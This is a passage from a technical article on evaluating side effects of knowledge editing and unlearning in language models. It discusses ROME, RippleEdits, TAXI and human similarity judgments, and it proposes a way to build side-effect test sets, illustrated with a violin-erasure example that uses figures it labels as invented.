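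GradSim can also be low between statements that a bilingual person would say mean the same thing. In Baichuan, which was trained on Chinese and English, it was mostly near zero between the Chinese and English versions of a fact, and edits in one language seldom carried over to the other. Side effects might likewise stay within one language, so a tester who translated the questions could miss them.

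Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing*, looked at how damage spreads after ROME edits. They trained six small models from scratch on invented facts, so that they knew everything the models had learned. ROME changes one weight matrix, $W$, to

$$\hat W=W+\Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}.$$

Here $k_*$ is the pattern of activity that represents the edited subject, $\Lambda$ is a push towards the new answer, and $C$ adjusts for the patterns that the layer usually receives. An input with a different pattern, $k$, gets the same push multiplied by $k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k$, so the push is stronger the more closely $k$ matches $k_*$.

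The edits mostly damaged other facts about the same subject. Only 17% to 57% of these stayed the same, depending on the model, compared with at least 99% of facts with the same relation but a different subject. In all six models, the facts about the edited subject that changed had relations that the model represented, on average, as more similar to the edited relation. In one model, the average similarity was 0.59 for the facts that changed and 0.49 for those that didn't.

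If larger models behave in the same way, CounterFact's neighbours are the facts that ROME is least likely to damage, because they share a relation and an answer with the edited fact but have different subjects. Editing Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue would put her films and birthplace at greater risk than Montesquieu's mother tongue. The formula may also explain why CounterFact+ found more damage when it stated the edit before each question, since mentioning the edited subject would bring back the pattern that triggers the push.

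Facts may also be more likely to change when their answers lie in crowded regions of the model's space, where a small shift is more likely to end at a different answer. In five of the six models, the facts that changed had answers in slightly denser regions. Edits to subjects with many connections also did more damage overall. In models trained on a network where a few subjects had most of the links, the rank correlation between connections and damage was between 0.82 and 0.94. This is partly because a subject with more facts has more that can be damaged. Still, the result suggests asking more questions about the target itself when it is well connected.

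Takahashi and colleagues' experiment shows that a tester who asked only about similar subjects would miss a lot of damage to the edited subject itself. The experiment doesn't test whether an edit about violins would spread to cellos, because the invented subjects were linked at random and no two were alike in the way those instruments are.

### Questions with the same form

Questions can also be similar in wording. Bushipaka and colleagues cite an earlier study in which unlearning affected syntactic neighbours most. This may not hold generally, since after NPO, Peleg and colleagues' model lost more correct answers on nearby subjects than on questions that only had the same form.

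*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the form of a question can matter as well as its topic. The researchers made a model forget ten invented authors, then trained it on harmless questions to see whether the authors' names would return. Training on questions about the forgotten authors' birthplaces and occupations brought back few names, while training on questions that asked for other authors' names brought back many more.

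To measure similarity of form, Yoon and colleagues counted the fewest single-character changes, $d$, that turn one sentence into another:

$$\text{similarity}=1-\frac{d}{\text{length of the longer sentence}}.$$

On this scale, the questions about other authors' names had an average similarity of 0.45 to the forgotten questions, compared with 0.23 for the questions about the same authors. The questions about names were also closer to the forgotten questions in the model's representations and gradients.

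This experiment measured recovery rather than damage. But the effect of training on one question on the answer to another depends on the dot product of their gradients, which is the same in either order. So if training on one question strongly affects another, training on the second should strongly affect the first. This is only approximate, because gradients change during training. Yoon and colleagues also found that rewording the forget set in many ways before unlearning let the model forget with less harm to its other abilities, which suggests that the shared form caused some of the damage.

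### People, an outside embedding or the model itself?

A tester could rank possible neighbours by human similarity, by distance in an outside embedding, or by closeness inside the model to be changed. Su's results support the outside embedding for choosing between broad topics. Closeness inside the model has more mathematical support, because the weights that two items share determine whether they change together. But the studies used different models, targets and measures of damage, so comparing their correlations would not show which measure of similarity predicts damage best.

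For human similarity, there is no direct evidence either way. It's tempting to argue that people's judgments agree fairly well with a model's, that closeness inside the model predicts damage, and that people's judgments must therefore predict damage too. This doesn't follow. If human similarity has a correlation of $r_1$ with closeness inside the model, and that closeness has a correlation of $r_2$ with damage, then the correlation between human similarity and damage can be anywhere in the range

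$$r_1r_2\pm\sqrt{(1-r_1^2)(1-r_2^2)}.$$

If both correlations are 0.7, the correlation between human similarity and damage can be anywhere from −0.02 to 1. Human similarity could therefore predict damage perfectly or not at all, depending on whether damage follows the parts of the model's organisation that people share or the parts that they don't.

The closest thing to a direct test is *Automating Evaluation of Diffusion Model Unlearning with (Vision-) Language Model World Knowledge* (2025). The researchers had a language model list concepts near the one they were erasing from an image generator. A model then ranked the list by relevance to the target concept three times, from different random starting orders, and the researchers averaged the ranks. They propose correlating the ranks of the ten nearest concepts with the damage to each. Replacing the model's ranks with human ones would test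 whether human similarity judgments predict damage. With only ten concepts, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be unlikely to arise by chance, so a clear answer would require many target concepts.

Image generators are probably the easiest place to try this. Many of Saha and colleagues' 79 objects, such as cups, forks and giraffes, are likely to be in THINGS, so human similarity estimates for them already exist. Researchers could erase each object, record the damage to the others, and compare how well human similarity, an outside embedding and the generator's own representations predict it. They would need to account for how well the generator drew each object before any erasure, so that cases like the oboe don't distort the comparison. Human similarity judgments would be worth collecting if they predicted damage that the other two measures did not.

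## When a neighbour changes, is it a side effect or a proper consequence?

Some neighbours of an edited fact should change too. If an engineer updates a model to say that Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami instead of Paris Saint-Germain, the model should also give a different league for him, but the same birthplace. A tester who counts every changed answer as damage will penalise an editing method for getting the league right. Human similarity judgments can't separate side effects from proper consequences on their own, because they measure how close two things are, not whether one fact follows from another.

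### Six tests for one edit

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2024) introduces RippleEdits, the best-known test of these consequences, built from facts in Wikidata, a public database. After each edit, the model must answer questions about other facts at most two links away from the edited one. In the paper's main example, the edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The table shows the test's six criteria, a question for each, and the percentage of correct answers from a Llama model with seven billion parameters after false edits about popular subjects. One column is for ROME and the other is for in-context editing, which leaves the weights unchanged and puts a sentence beginning "Imagine that" before each question.

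| Criterion | Example question | Should the answer change? | ROME | In-context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Who is Nicholas's sibling? | yes | 22.0 | 57.2 |
| Compositionality I | What are the professions of Prince's siblings? | yes | 37.4 | 85.1 |
| Compositionality II | Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | yes | 16.2 | 67.6 |
| Subject aliasing | Who are the siblings of Prince Roger Nelson? | yes | 100 | 100 |
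| Preservation | Who is Prince's sibling, other than Nicholas? | no | 100 | 100 |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | no | 20.6 | 78.0 |

ROME seldom updated facts that depended on the edit, and it damaged most other facts about the subject. Cohen and colleagues used only questions the model had answered correctly before the edit, so a score of 20.6% for relation specificity means the model lost about four fifths of those correct answers. This agrees with Takahashi and colleagues' finding that ROME mostly damages other facts about the edited subject.

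The perfect preservation scores are less impressive because there was only about one preservation question for every two edits, and an answer counted as correct if it contained any one of the subject's remaining siblings, awards or other items the question asked for.

A model can change its answer without working out the consequence of an edit. Cohen and colleagues read 200 of the Llama model's wrong answers after ROME edits. The model had kept its original answer in only 20.5% of cases. In 45% it declined to answer, for instance by calling the matter unknown, and in 34.5% it gave a wrong or unrelated answer. Testers therefore need to write down the new answer they expect, because a test that only checks for change would pass most of these failures.

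Newer editing methods still fail to make some of the changes they should and lose facts they should keep. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested five methods on GPT-J, dividing the facts around each edit into those that should change and those that should stay. On average, 62.5% of the facts that should have changed did so correctly, and the model lost 64.7% of the facts it should have kept. AlphaEdit made more of the wanted changes than ROME (66.8% against 60.5%), but it lost more of the facts it should have kept (71.2% against 65.9%). Someone who looked at only one of these rates could choose the wrong method.

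Huang and colleagues also developed a method that accounts for both groups of facts before changing the weights, and skips edits that look too risky. On a Llama 3 model, it scored 72.1% for logical generalisation and 72.4% for relation specificity, compared with 63.1% and 58.7% for the best of the other methods.

When the facts to be kept lay closer to the edit inside the model, the model lost more of them. Wanted changes were most frequent at moderate closeness, perhaps because facts that lie very close together are hard to move to different answers. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) reports that a newer measure predicts these effects better than GradSim. Both measures can help a tester guess which facts will change, but neither can determine which facts should change.

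RippleEdits scores from different papers are hard to compare. On edits about popular subjects, *SUIT* (2025) reports a preservation score of 7% for MEMIT, while Cohen and colleagues reported 100% on two older models. The difference could come from the models or from the edits each paper counted. The benchmark scores a method only on its successful edits, and in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) the number of these ranged from 18 to 99 out of 100. A method that succeeds only on the easiest edits may therefore score better than one that succeeds on nearly all of them.

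### Turning a cobra into a dog

Cohen and colleagues had to decide by hand which of their 54 relations depend on which others, and they acknowledge that it is unclear how to automate this. *TAXI* (Powell, Gerych and Hartvigsen, 2024) avoids much of the difficulty by editing only what kind of thing something is. If an edit makes the cobra a kind of dog, the cobra should bark and play fetch. The benchmark's 976 edits cover animals, plants, foods, drinks, vehicles and musical instruments.

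For an edit from an old category $c$ to a new one $c^*$, with properties $p^{c}$ and $p^{c^*}$, Powell and colleagues divide the properties that the subject should have afterwards into two sets:

$$\text{should be new: } p^{c^*}\setminus p^{c}, \qquad \text{should stay: } p^{c^*}\cap p^{c}.$$

If a pitbull becomes a cat, it should gain the properties that cats have and dogs lack, and it should still be a mammal. *Consistency* is accuracy on the new properties, and *invariance* is accuracy on the shared ones. The questions are multiple choice, and guessing would score about 25%.

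| | Unedited Llama 2 | Fine-tuning | ROME | In-context | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 14% | 23% | 43% | 47% | 86% |
| Invariance | 78% | 73% | 76% | 91% | 91% |

Fine-tuning taught the model the new category in 98% of cases but barely affected the properties that should have changed with it. The unedited model scored below chance on consistency because it still selected the old category's properties, which was reasonable before the edit.

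The human scores come from 19 Americans, who each answered 100 questions after being told to imagine that the subject belonged to the new category. The group was small, but they made 1,900 judgments, and their 86% accuracy suggests that people mostly agree about what follows from a clear change of category. Testers could therefore ask volunteers which answers should change, at least for everyday things.

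TAXI's questions are about the edited subject, so they don't test whether the edit also changes the model's answers about other snakes, such as whether they bark. A tester would need to add questions about rattlesnakes and pythons, and the answers to those should stay the same. Similarity data would be useful for choosing these questions.

### From robins to sparrows

Psychologists have studied how people extend a newly learned property from one category to another, which is a closely related question. For example, people who learn that robins have sesamoid bones might be asked how strongly this suggests that sparrows have them too. In 1990, Daniel Osherson and colleagues proposed the *similarity-coverage model*, which *A Relevance Theory of Induction* counts among the most influential accounts of this kind of reasoning.

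According to the model, the answer depends partly on how similar robins are to sparrows. It also depends on coverage, which is how well robins represent the smallest familiar category that contains both birds. For a known case $p$ and a new case $c$, the strength of the argument is

$$\alpha\,\text{sim}(p,c)+(1-\alpha)\,\frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{k\in K}\text{sim}(p,k),$$

where $K$ contains the members of that category and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two parts. Suppose, with invented figures, that the only birds are robins, sparrows, eagles and penguins, and that their similarities to robins are 1, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. The coverage is the average, 0.65. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, the argument from robins to sparrows has a strength of $0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.65=0.78$.

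The argument from robins to whales is much weaker. The smallest category that contains both is animals. If we add whales and dogs to the list, each with a similarity of 0.1 to robins, the coverage falls to 0.47 and the strength to 0.28.

When people know several cases, the model uses each animal's similarity to the closest known case. Learning that penguins also have the bones raises the coverage of birds from 0.65 to 0.85, assuming that eagles are no more like penguins than like robins. Learning this about sparrows instead raises coverage only to 0.68, assuming that sparrows are no more like eagles or penguins than robins are. So a varied set of examples is better evidence about the whole category.

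None of these arguments is logically valid, since robins could have sesamoid bones and sparrows could lack them. The psychological model describes which guesses people find convincing. If an engineer edits a fact about robins and the AI model changes its answer about sparrows, people might do the same, but the edit didn't require it.

Similarity also influences people's judgments when logic alone should decide. In a 1998 study described by Rodriguez and colleagues, Steven Sloman found that people were more willing to extend a new property from birds to robins than from birds to penguins, although they agreed that both were birds. If every bird has the property, robins and penguins both have it. A tester who relied on people's willingness to extend a property to decide what should change would be too lenient with a model that failed to apply a change about all birds to penguins.

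*Semantic Memory Redux* (Murphy, Hampton and Milovanovic, 2012) suggests why this happens. Murphy and colleagues taught people invented categories arranged in levels and timed their answers to questions about them. If people reason up through the levels one at a time, they should take longer to connect categories that are further apart. Only the last of four experiments showed this pattern. In that experiment, people had learned the hierarchy as pairs of category names. Murphy and colleagues conclude that people can reason through a hierarchy but avoid doing so when possible. Testers who want volunteers to judge what follows from an edit should therefore state the edit and ask about its consequences, as Powell and colleagues did, rather than ask what is similar.

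### Do language models reason from categories or from similarity?

Rodriguez and colleagues tested whether language models extend properties based on category membership, similarity or both. They used 2,016 pairs of a category and a member, such as toy and doll, and 2,016 pairs of a category and a non-member. Half of the non-members were the items most similar to the category, and half were the least similar. They asked models questions such as whether robins are daxable, given that birds are. "Daxable" is an invented word, so the models couldn't rely on prior knowledge of the property.

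The four models were Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and two sizes of Gemma 2. With outsiders chosen using SPoSE, the embedding built from human odd-one-out choices, the models gave the answer that category membership implies 79% to 85% of the time. When the question switched to a different property from the one in the premise, they correctly preferred "no" in at least 83% of cases, so they weren't simply answering "yes" to everything.

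Similarity also mattered. The rank correlation between a model's preference for "yes" and SPoSE similarity was between 0.59 and 0.68, compared with 0.26 to 0.42 for an embedding learned from text. These correlations partly reflect membership, since a quarter of all the pairs were outsiders chosen for being unlike the category. But similarity also made a difference among members alone and among outsiders alone. On average, the models mostly answered yes to members, even unusual ones, and no to outsiders, even similar ones. The exception was Llama 3, which tended to answer yes to outsiders with high SPoSE similarity.

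The models were less sensitive to the direction of an inference. If all birds are daxable, then robins are, but robins could be daxable even if other birds aren't. When Rodriguez and colleagues swapped the two categories, the models changed their answer from yes to no in only 24% to 49% of cases. The smallest model's rate rose from 24% to 55% with a different prompt, so the result depends a good deal on the wording.

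To find out whether the models store membership separately from similarity, Rodriguez and colleagues swapped parts of their activations:

1. They gave a model one question that calls for "no", such as whether orchids are daxable given that birds are, and one that calls for "yes", such as the same question about robins.
2. They recorded the activations for both questions at one layer and one position in the text. Then they looked for the part of the activations that carries the information "the second thing is a kind of the first". This part needn't match any single number in the list, so they trained a program to rotate the axes until it could isolate it.
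3. They replaced that part of the activations for orchids with the same part from the question about robins, and left the rest alone.
4. They let the model finish, and checked whether its answer about orchids had become "yes".

At the best location in each model, the swap had the expected effect in 80% to 85% of new cases. When Rodriguez and colleagues tried the same swaps on harder cases, with only members unlike their category and non-members similar to it, the success rate fell to between 63% and 67%. Similarity shouldn't have affected the success rate if the swapped part carried only membership information, so they conclude that the models' representations of membership and similarity are entangled.

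The evidence for entanglement is good but not conclusive. When Rodriguez and colleagues measured similarity with the text embedding, success fell by only three to five percentage points. The models' ordinary answers were also less clear-cut in the harder cases, which could lower the success rate regardless of where the information is stored.

If the two are entangled, an edit about birds may well affect bees and miss some of the penguins. SPoSE places bees closer to "bird" than it places penguins. Similarity would then be good for predicting where the edit spreads but poor for deciding where it should spread. A tester would need to label a change to bees as a side effect and a change to penguins as a proper consequence.

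Rodriguez and colleagues put the new property in the prompt, but many edits change the model's weights. In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a model learns a property in training. They mixed sentences about eight invented things into the training text of models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The eight formed a hierarchy in which closer relatives shared more properties. One further property appeared with only one of the eight. The models learned to assign that property a higher probability for the thing's closest relative than they assigned to similar properties of more distant relatives. This difference disappeared when the researchers removed the shared properties from the text.

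A fact a model learns about one item can therefore spread to related items when nothing requires it to. The effect was weaker in larger models trained on the same data, possibly because they memorise individual facts more easily, so it may be small in the largest models. The experiment can't separate the effect of category from that of similarity, because the shared properties defined both.

### The neighbours depend on the property

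Rodriguez and colleagues cite a 1994 study by Evan Heit and Joshua Rubinstein as evidence that the kind of similarity people use to extend a property from one animal to another depends on the property. A biological property, such as having an ulnar artery, tends to follow kinship, so people might extend it from bears to whales because both are mammals. A behaviour, such as studying food before attacking it, may follow a shared way of life, so people might extend it from tigers to eagles because both are predators. People might extend other behaviours between animals that share a habitat or diet.

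People should therefore judge similarity with respect to the property being edited. For example, the guitar is an obvious neighbour if an edit changes the wood that violins are made of, but the flute is more relevant if it changes where violinists sit in an orchestra.

### Must change, must not change or undecided

Even with the right property, human similarity shows only what is near and how people would probably generalise. It can't show what logic requires or what the developer is trying to achieve. Testers could deal with this by giving every item one of three labels before they run the test. For an edit, two questions are enough:

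1. Could the original answer still be correct if the edit is true? If not, the item *must change*, and the tester writes down the new answer.
2. If it could, does the edit or its stated purpose give a reason to doubt the original answer? If not, the item *must not change*. If so, it is *undecided*.

In Messi's case, his league must change and his birthplace must not. His country of residence is better left undecided when the edit names only the team, since some players live across a border from their club. Cohen and colleagues, however, give it as an example of something that changes with his team. The table applies the rule to an invented edit that gives the violin five strings instead of four.

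| Question | Original answer | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many strings does a fiddle have? | four | must change, to five | "fiddle" is another name for the violin |
| How many strings are there in a string quartet? | 16 | must change, to 18 | two of the four instruments are violins |
| How many strings does a cello have? | four | must not change | the edit is only about violins |
| What is the hair on a violin bow made of? | horsehair | must not change | it doesn't depend on the number of strings |
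| What is the lowest note on a violin? | the G below middle C | undecided | the new string could be lower or higher than the others |

A cello is much more like a violin than a string quartet is, yet the edit to the violin must change the answer about the quartet and must not change the answer about the cello. Resemblance to one edited item shouldn't count as a reason for doubt, because nearly every neighbour would then be undecided. But if a developer makes a varied group of edits, such as giving the violin, the viola and the double bass a fifth string, the coverage part of Osherson's model suggests that people would begin to wonder about the cello. The tester should then ask the developer what to expect.

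Experts can disagree about the labels, and even a single paper can support conflicting ones. In Cohen and colleagues' main example, Prince's mother should stay the same after he gains a sibling, Nicholas. Elsewhere they describe a rule that siblings have the same mother, which would make Nicholas's mother Prince's as well. Since half-siblings can have different mothers, "undecided" seems the safest label. Such problems are probably uncommon in simple benchmarks. Huang and colleagues checked facts related to 200 RippleEdits edits and judged that about 95% of those marked for change and 97% of those marked for keeping were labelled correctly.

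In unlearning and concept erasure, there is no new fact to draw conclusions from, so the developer's purpose matters more in deciding whether a change is a side effect. The first question is whether a correct answer would reveal something the developer wants the model to lose. If a developer erases uranium because of the risk of weapons, answers about enrichment must change, but the model could reasonably keep the element's atomic number. If the purpose were to remove everything about uranium, the model would have to lose both, even though their similarity to uranium would be unchanged.

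Testers should report separate scores for the items that must change and those that must not, since an average could hide a failure in either group. They should leave undecided items out of both scores, but still report how many there were and how many changed. They should finalise the labels before anyone sees the edited model's answers, because otherwise they might be tempted to move an embarrassing failure into the undecided group.

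## How could a test set be built from human judgments?

To build a side-effect test set from human judgments, a tester would gather possible neighbours of the target, measure how similar people find each one to the target, and pick items at different levels of similarity. This procedure is a proposal, since researchers have tried most of the steps separately but nobody seems to have combined them. The example is again a model that should forget about violins, and all its test results are invented.

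### Collecting candidates

The tester first writes down the target and the kind of similarity that makes something its neighbour. Here, the target is all the model's information about violins, including particular kinds such as the Amati. Volunteers will compare things by "what they are and how people use them", which should stop them from matching words by spelling or objects by colour.

Candidate test items can come from several sources. THINGSplus lists 33 musical instruments with a typicality rating for each. WordNet supplies the violin's siblings, such as the viola and the double bass. Word associations should add related objects such as the bow, and the model's own embedding, taken before the intervention, may add items that nobody would think of. The tester then removes anything that belongs to the target.

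Joining these lists takes some care. *THINGS*, the paper that introduced the object database, provides a WordNet entry for each object, which helps distinguish a violin bow from an archery bow. The Small World of Words has only the words, so Huynh accepted only exact matches. Ignoring capitalization would have matched nine more objects, but two of those words were in the association data as people's names. Huynh found a match for 87% of natural things but only 62% of manufactured ones. Most of the violin's neighbours are manufactured, so the tester should look up the missing ones by hand.

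Similarity scores from different norms shouldn't go into one ranking. *The Centre for Speech, Language and the Brain (CSLB) concept property norms* reports a rank correlation of only 0.62 between similarities calculated from the CSLB feature lists and those calculated from the older McRae lists, for the 415 objects in both. *Semantic properties and categorization norms for the 260 Snodgrass and Vanderwart objects* suggests that such lists differ partly because the CSLB researchers made sure that every object had close relatives on the list, which probably made objects in the same category look more alike. The same study found that similarity within a category varied more when people listed the features of pictures than when they worked from words. For a language model, norms based on words seem better.

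The tester also needs some words that look like the target but differ in meaning. In *Characterizing the semantic and form-based similarity spaces of the mental lexicon*, Ansteeg, Leoné and Dijkstra (2022) had Dutch speakers sort 70 nouns by meaning, sound and spelling in separate sessions. The researchers picked words whose similarities in meaning and form differ. For example, *trompet* (trumpet) is like *viool* (violin) only in meaning, while *trommel* (drum) is like *schommel* (a swing) only in form. Participants found it harder to sort by sound and spelling than by meaning, and they agreed with each other less when they did.

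Counting letter changes is therefore a better way to find lookalikes than asking volunteers. On the scale that Yoon and colleagues used, "violet" has a similarity of 0.67 to "violin", and "cello" has 0.17. "Viola" also scores 0.67, but it is close to "violin" in meaning too. If an intervention on "violin" damages the model's handling of violas but not cellos, the similar spelling may be the cause.

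### How many judgments does a map need?

Suppose this leaves 59 candidates. The tester can't rank them using existing data, because the THINGS triplets include few comparisons among instruments and, since the database covers objects, none involving the city of Cremona. The tester therefore runs a new triplet task, asking people, for example, whether a cello or a flute is more similar to a violin. A program then places all 60 items on a map so that the distances fit the answers.

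Jain, Jamieson and Nowak (2016), in *Finite Sample Prediction and Recovery Bounds for Ordinal Embedding*, analysed how many answers such a map needs. In one version of their model, the probability that someone judges item $j$ to be closer than item $k$ to item $i$ is

$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{D_{ij}-D_{ik}}},$$

where $D_{ij}$ is the squared distance between $i$ and $j$. If the squared distance from the violin is 1 for the cello and 3 for the flute, 88% of people should choose the cello.

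They found that the number of judgments has to grow in proportion to $d\,n\log n$ for $n$ items in $d$ dimensions. This is roughly because putting $n$ items in order along one line takes about $n\log_2 n$ comparisons, and a map needs an order along each of its dimensions. Above that level, the limit they proved on the map's extra prediction error shrinks with the square root of the number of judgments, so halving the limit takes four times as many judgments.

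The theory is too loose to supply an exact number, so the tester has to borrow a multiplier from practice. Studdiford and colleagues used 2,500 judgments for their 46 round objects in two dimensions, which is about five times $d\,n\log_2 n$. At that rate, 60 items in five dimensions need

$$5\times5\times60\times\log_2 60\approx 8{,}900 \text{ judgments}.$$

The 8,900 judgments are about 9% of the 102,660 possible questions. Suresh and colleagues used a higher rate, collecting 3,600 judgments for 30 items in three dimensions, which would mean about 14,400 for the violin map. However, *Learning Low-Dimensional Metrics* (2017) shows that if all the items lie within a limited distance of the map's centre, the number needed can be much smaller than the $d\,n\log n$ rule suggests and need not depend on the number of dimensions. It seems sensible to start with 8,900 and collect more if the map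 predicts poorly.

The participants in Suresh and colleagues' study answered 200 questions each, so 8,900 judgments would take about 45 people. Ansteeg and colleagues had to exclude 18 of their 73 participants, ten of them because they had misunderstood the task or sorted by the wrong quality, so the tester should recruit about 60 people to allow for similar losses. Paying them five cents a judgment, ten times the rate for THINGS, would cost $600.

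For a single target such as the violin, the tester can save money by making it the reference item in every question. A random set of questions uses the violin as the reference in only one of every 60. With the reference fixed, the tester needs only a ranking of the candidates, which is like a map with one dimension. The same rule then gives about 1,700 judgments, or nearly 60 comparisons for each candidate. A full map is worth the extra money if the developer plans to erase several of the items on it, because one set of judgments can serve them all.

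### Can the map predict new answers?

Suresh and colleagues fitted their map to 90% of the judgments and used it to predict the rest. It got 75% right, the same rate at which people agreed with one another. Guessing would score 50%. The tester should also fit the map to most of the judgments and predict the rest. To choose the number of dimensions, the tester can try several and keep the one that best predicts a separate batch of judgments. A final batch of 900 unused judgments would measure accuracy to within about three percentage points.

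Many random questions are easy, such as whether a cello or a kettle is more like a violin, so a good overall score isn't enough. The tester should also calculate accuracy separately for questions that compare close candidates, such as whether a viola or a cello is more like a violin. Published Dutch ratings of how similar pairs of musical instruments are could serve as an outside check on that part of the map.

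Everyone should answer some of the same questions. Suresh and colleagues gave each person a different random set, so they couldn't easily calculate how reliable the judgments were. If everyone gets the same 20 questions among their 200, the tester can measure agreement and see how divided people are on each of those questions. Victor and colleagues' methods also need these repeated questions. The tester can use these methods to check for symmetry and to see whether the judgments fit a tree, in which the distance between two items is the length of the path along the branches. If a tree fits much better than a map, the tester could form the bands from path lengths instead.

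A few questions with obvious answers will catch people who click at random. To catch people who judge by the wrong quality, the tester can ask volunteers at the end how they made their choices, as Ansteeg and colleagues did. The tester should set the rules for excluding people before collecting the data.

### Could a language model answer instead?

Language models can substitute well for human raters in related tasks. *Can GPT replace human raters?* (2025) tested three GPT models using the instructions that people had received for rating metaphors. The models' ratings correlated highly with human ratings on all three qualities tested. GPT-4o, the largest and newest model, came closest to people in both Italian and English. The models' familiarity ratings also predicted people's response times and brain activity about as well as human ratings did, except when researchers collected the models'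 ratings through the ChatGPT website.

This evidence is encouraging but indirect, because rating the familiarity of a metaphor is quite different from deciding whether a viola or a cello is more like a violin. In the similarity studies, the best models did only about as well as one extra volunteer, and some did poorly when asked about size.

The wording of the question also matters. In one version of a word game, Huynh had small models answer by giving the letter of a labelled option. Their choices had no measurable connection with the item in the question, and in 11 of 32 combinations of model, topic and label style, the model chose the same letter every time. A tester should therefore have the model reply with the item's name, and ask each question with the options in both orders. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025) is a practical guide to using models alongside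 human ratings.

A reasonable compromise is to have a model answer most of the questions and people answer 500, mainly about close neighbours. Those 500 answers would estimate the model's rate of agreement with people to within about four percentage points. The model should come from a different family from the one under test, since models in the same family may share the same gaps. Using a model saves only a few hundred dollars for a single target, so it makes most sense for work on thousands of edits.

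### Choosing and matching the items

Once every candidate's similarity to the violin is known, the tester can divide the candidates into bands by similarity and choose, for example, 40 items with 20 questions each.

| Group | Possible items | Number |
|---|---|---|
| near | viola, cello, double bass | 8 |
| middle | guitar, harp, flute | 8 |
| far | drum, chime | 8 |
| distant controls | hammer, kettle | 6 |
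| associates | bow, orchestra, Cremona | 6 |
| lookalikes | violet, violence | 4 |

The middle and far bands should contain both typical and atypical instruments. The associates and lookalikes get their own groups because the tester chose them for reasons other than similarity. Otherwise, a bow would be hard to pick out among things that are only moderately similar to a violin.

The bands should also match in other properties, such as word frequency. "Viola" is a much rarer word than "hammer", so a model has probably seen fewer texts about violas and may know less about them. If it then loses more of what it knew about violas than about hammers, the cause could be the rarity of violas rather than their closeness to violins. A tool with an equally rare name, such as a trowel or a mallet, would be a fairer control. Psychologists routinely match words in this way. One brain-imaging study, *Representation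 of Semantic Similarity in the Left Intraparietal Sulcus*, matched its 12 musical instruments and 12 vehicles on word frequency, word length, familiarity and the age at which people learn the words, among other things.

Matching on the model's accuracy before the intervention is just as important, because concepts the model already handles poorly, like the oboe in Bui and colleagues' image generator, can get worse no matter which concept is targeted. If the original model answers 65% of the questions about near items correctly, it should score about 65% on the distant controls too. The tester should do this matching with different questions from those used to measure side effects. Otherwise an item could be selected because of a few lucky guesses, and its score would tend to fall on the next test even if the model hadn't changed.

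Perfect matches will be rare, since there are only so many bowed instruments. The tester can allow for the remaining differences with a regression,

$$\text{damage}_i=a+b\,s_i+c\log(\text{frequency}_i)+g\,(\text{accuracy before})_i+\text{error}_i,$$

where $s_i$ is the similarity of item $i$ to the violin. The number $b$ then estimates how much damage rises with similarity among items that are equally common and were equally well known.

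The tester should choose items without looking at how the changed model performs on them. Huynh followed a similar rule, fixing the items and the scoring before running any model, and published the wider pool the final items came from. A side-effect test also needs a label on each question for whether its answer may change, and only questions whose answers must stay the same count towards damage.

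### Keeping the test out of training

Many unlearning methods also train the model on a retain set. If that set contains the test questions, a good score may show only that the model learned the answers, as Peleg and colleagues found with NPO.

The tester can avoid this by splitting each band at random before training. The developer may use one half in the retain set, and the tester keeps the other half hidden. Comparing the two halves shows whether protecting some instruments also protects the rest. If the nearest band is too small to split (WordNet lists only four siblings of the violin), the tester can instead divide the questions about each item, making sure that no hidden question rewords one in the retain set.

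Publishing the whole test would let later developers train on it, so part of it should stay private. Licences can also limit what a tester publishes. The Small World of Words licence doesn't let others redistribute its data, so Huynh released only scores calculated from it.

### Plotting damage against similarity

The analysis starts with a plot of each item's damage against its similarity to the target. Damage is the percentage of answers that changed when they should have stayed the same. The table shows invented figures for ten of the items. Those for the cello, guitar, flute and hammer match the first invented example, where 52% of the answers about cellos stayed the same.

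| Item | Similarity to violin | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| viola | 0.9 | 41% |
| cello | 0.8 | 48% |
| double bass | 0.7 | 30% |
| guitar | 0.6 | 8% |
| harp | 0.5 | 14% |
| flute | 0.4 | 6% |
| drum | 0.3 | 5% |
| chime | 0.2 | 9% |
| kettle | 0.1 | 2% |
| hammer | 0.0 | 1% |

The slope of the best-fitting straight line, leaving out frequency and earlier accuracy for simplicity, is

$$b=\frac{\sum_i(s_i-\bar s)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sum_i(s_i-\bar s)^2}=\frac{40.2}{0.825}\approx 49,$$

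where $y_i$ is the damage to item $i$ and the bars mean averages. Damage therefore rises by about 4.9 percentage points for each 0.1 of similarity. The usual formula gives a 95% confidence interval of 2.6 to 7.2 points. With the 30 items in the four similarity bands and the same amount of scatter, the interval would be about half as wide.

The plot shows that the line overestimates the damage to the guitar, predicting 24% when the guitar lost only 8%, and underestimates the damage to the cello. The three bowed instruments account for almost three quarters of the damage in the table. When the points don't lie evenly around the line, a *bootstrap* gives a more trustworthy interval for the slope. The tester draws ten items at random from the original ten, allowing repeats, and recalculates the slope. After thousands of such draws, the middle 95% of these slopes form the interval. The tester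 should draw whole items rather than single questions, because an intervention that spoils one answer about the cello is likely to spoil others.

An intervention can have a slope of zero and still do widespread damage. The average damage in the table is 16.4%, and an intervention that did that much damage to every item, including the hammer, would have a slope of zero. Testers should therefore report the damage to the distant controls along with the slope.

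The results should also include the worst group and the worst item. In this example, the three bowed instruments lost 40% of their answers on average. Among the associates, the bow lost 45% and the orchestra 20%, while "violet" lost 27%. The cello lost the most, at 48%. The worst item needs a second test with new questions, because the lowest of many scores is partly due to chance. If an intervention had a 10% chance of changing each answer, regardless of the item, there would still be an 83% chance that at least one of the 40 items lost five or more of its 20 answers.

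### Which kind of similarity predicts the damage?

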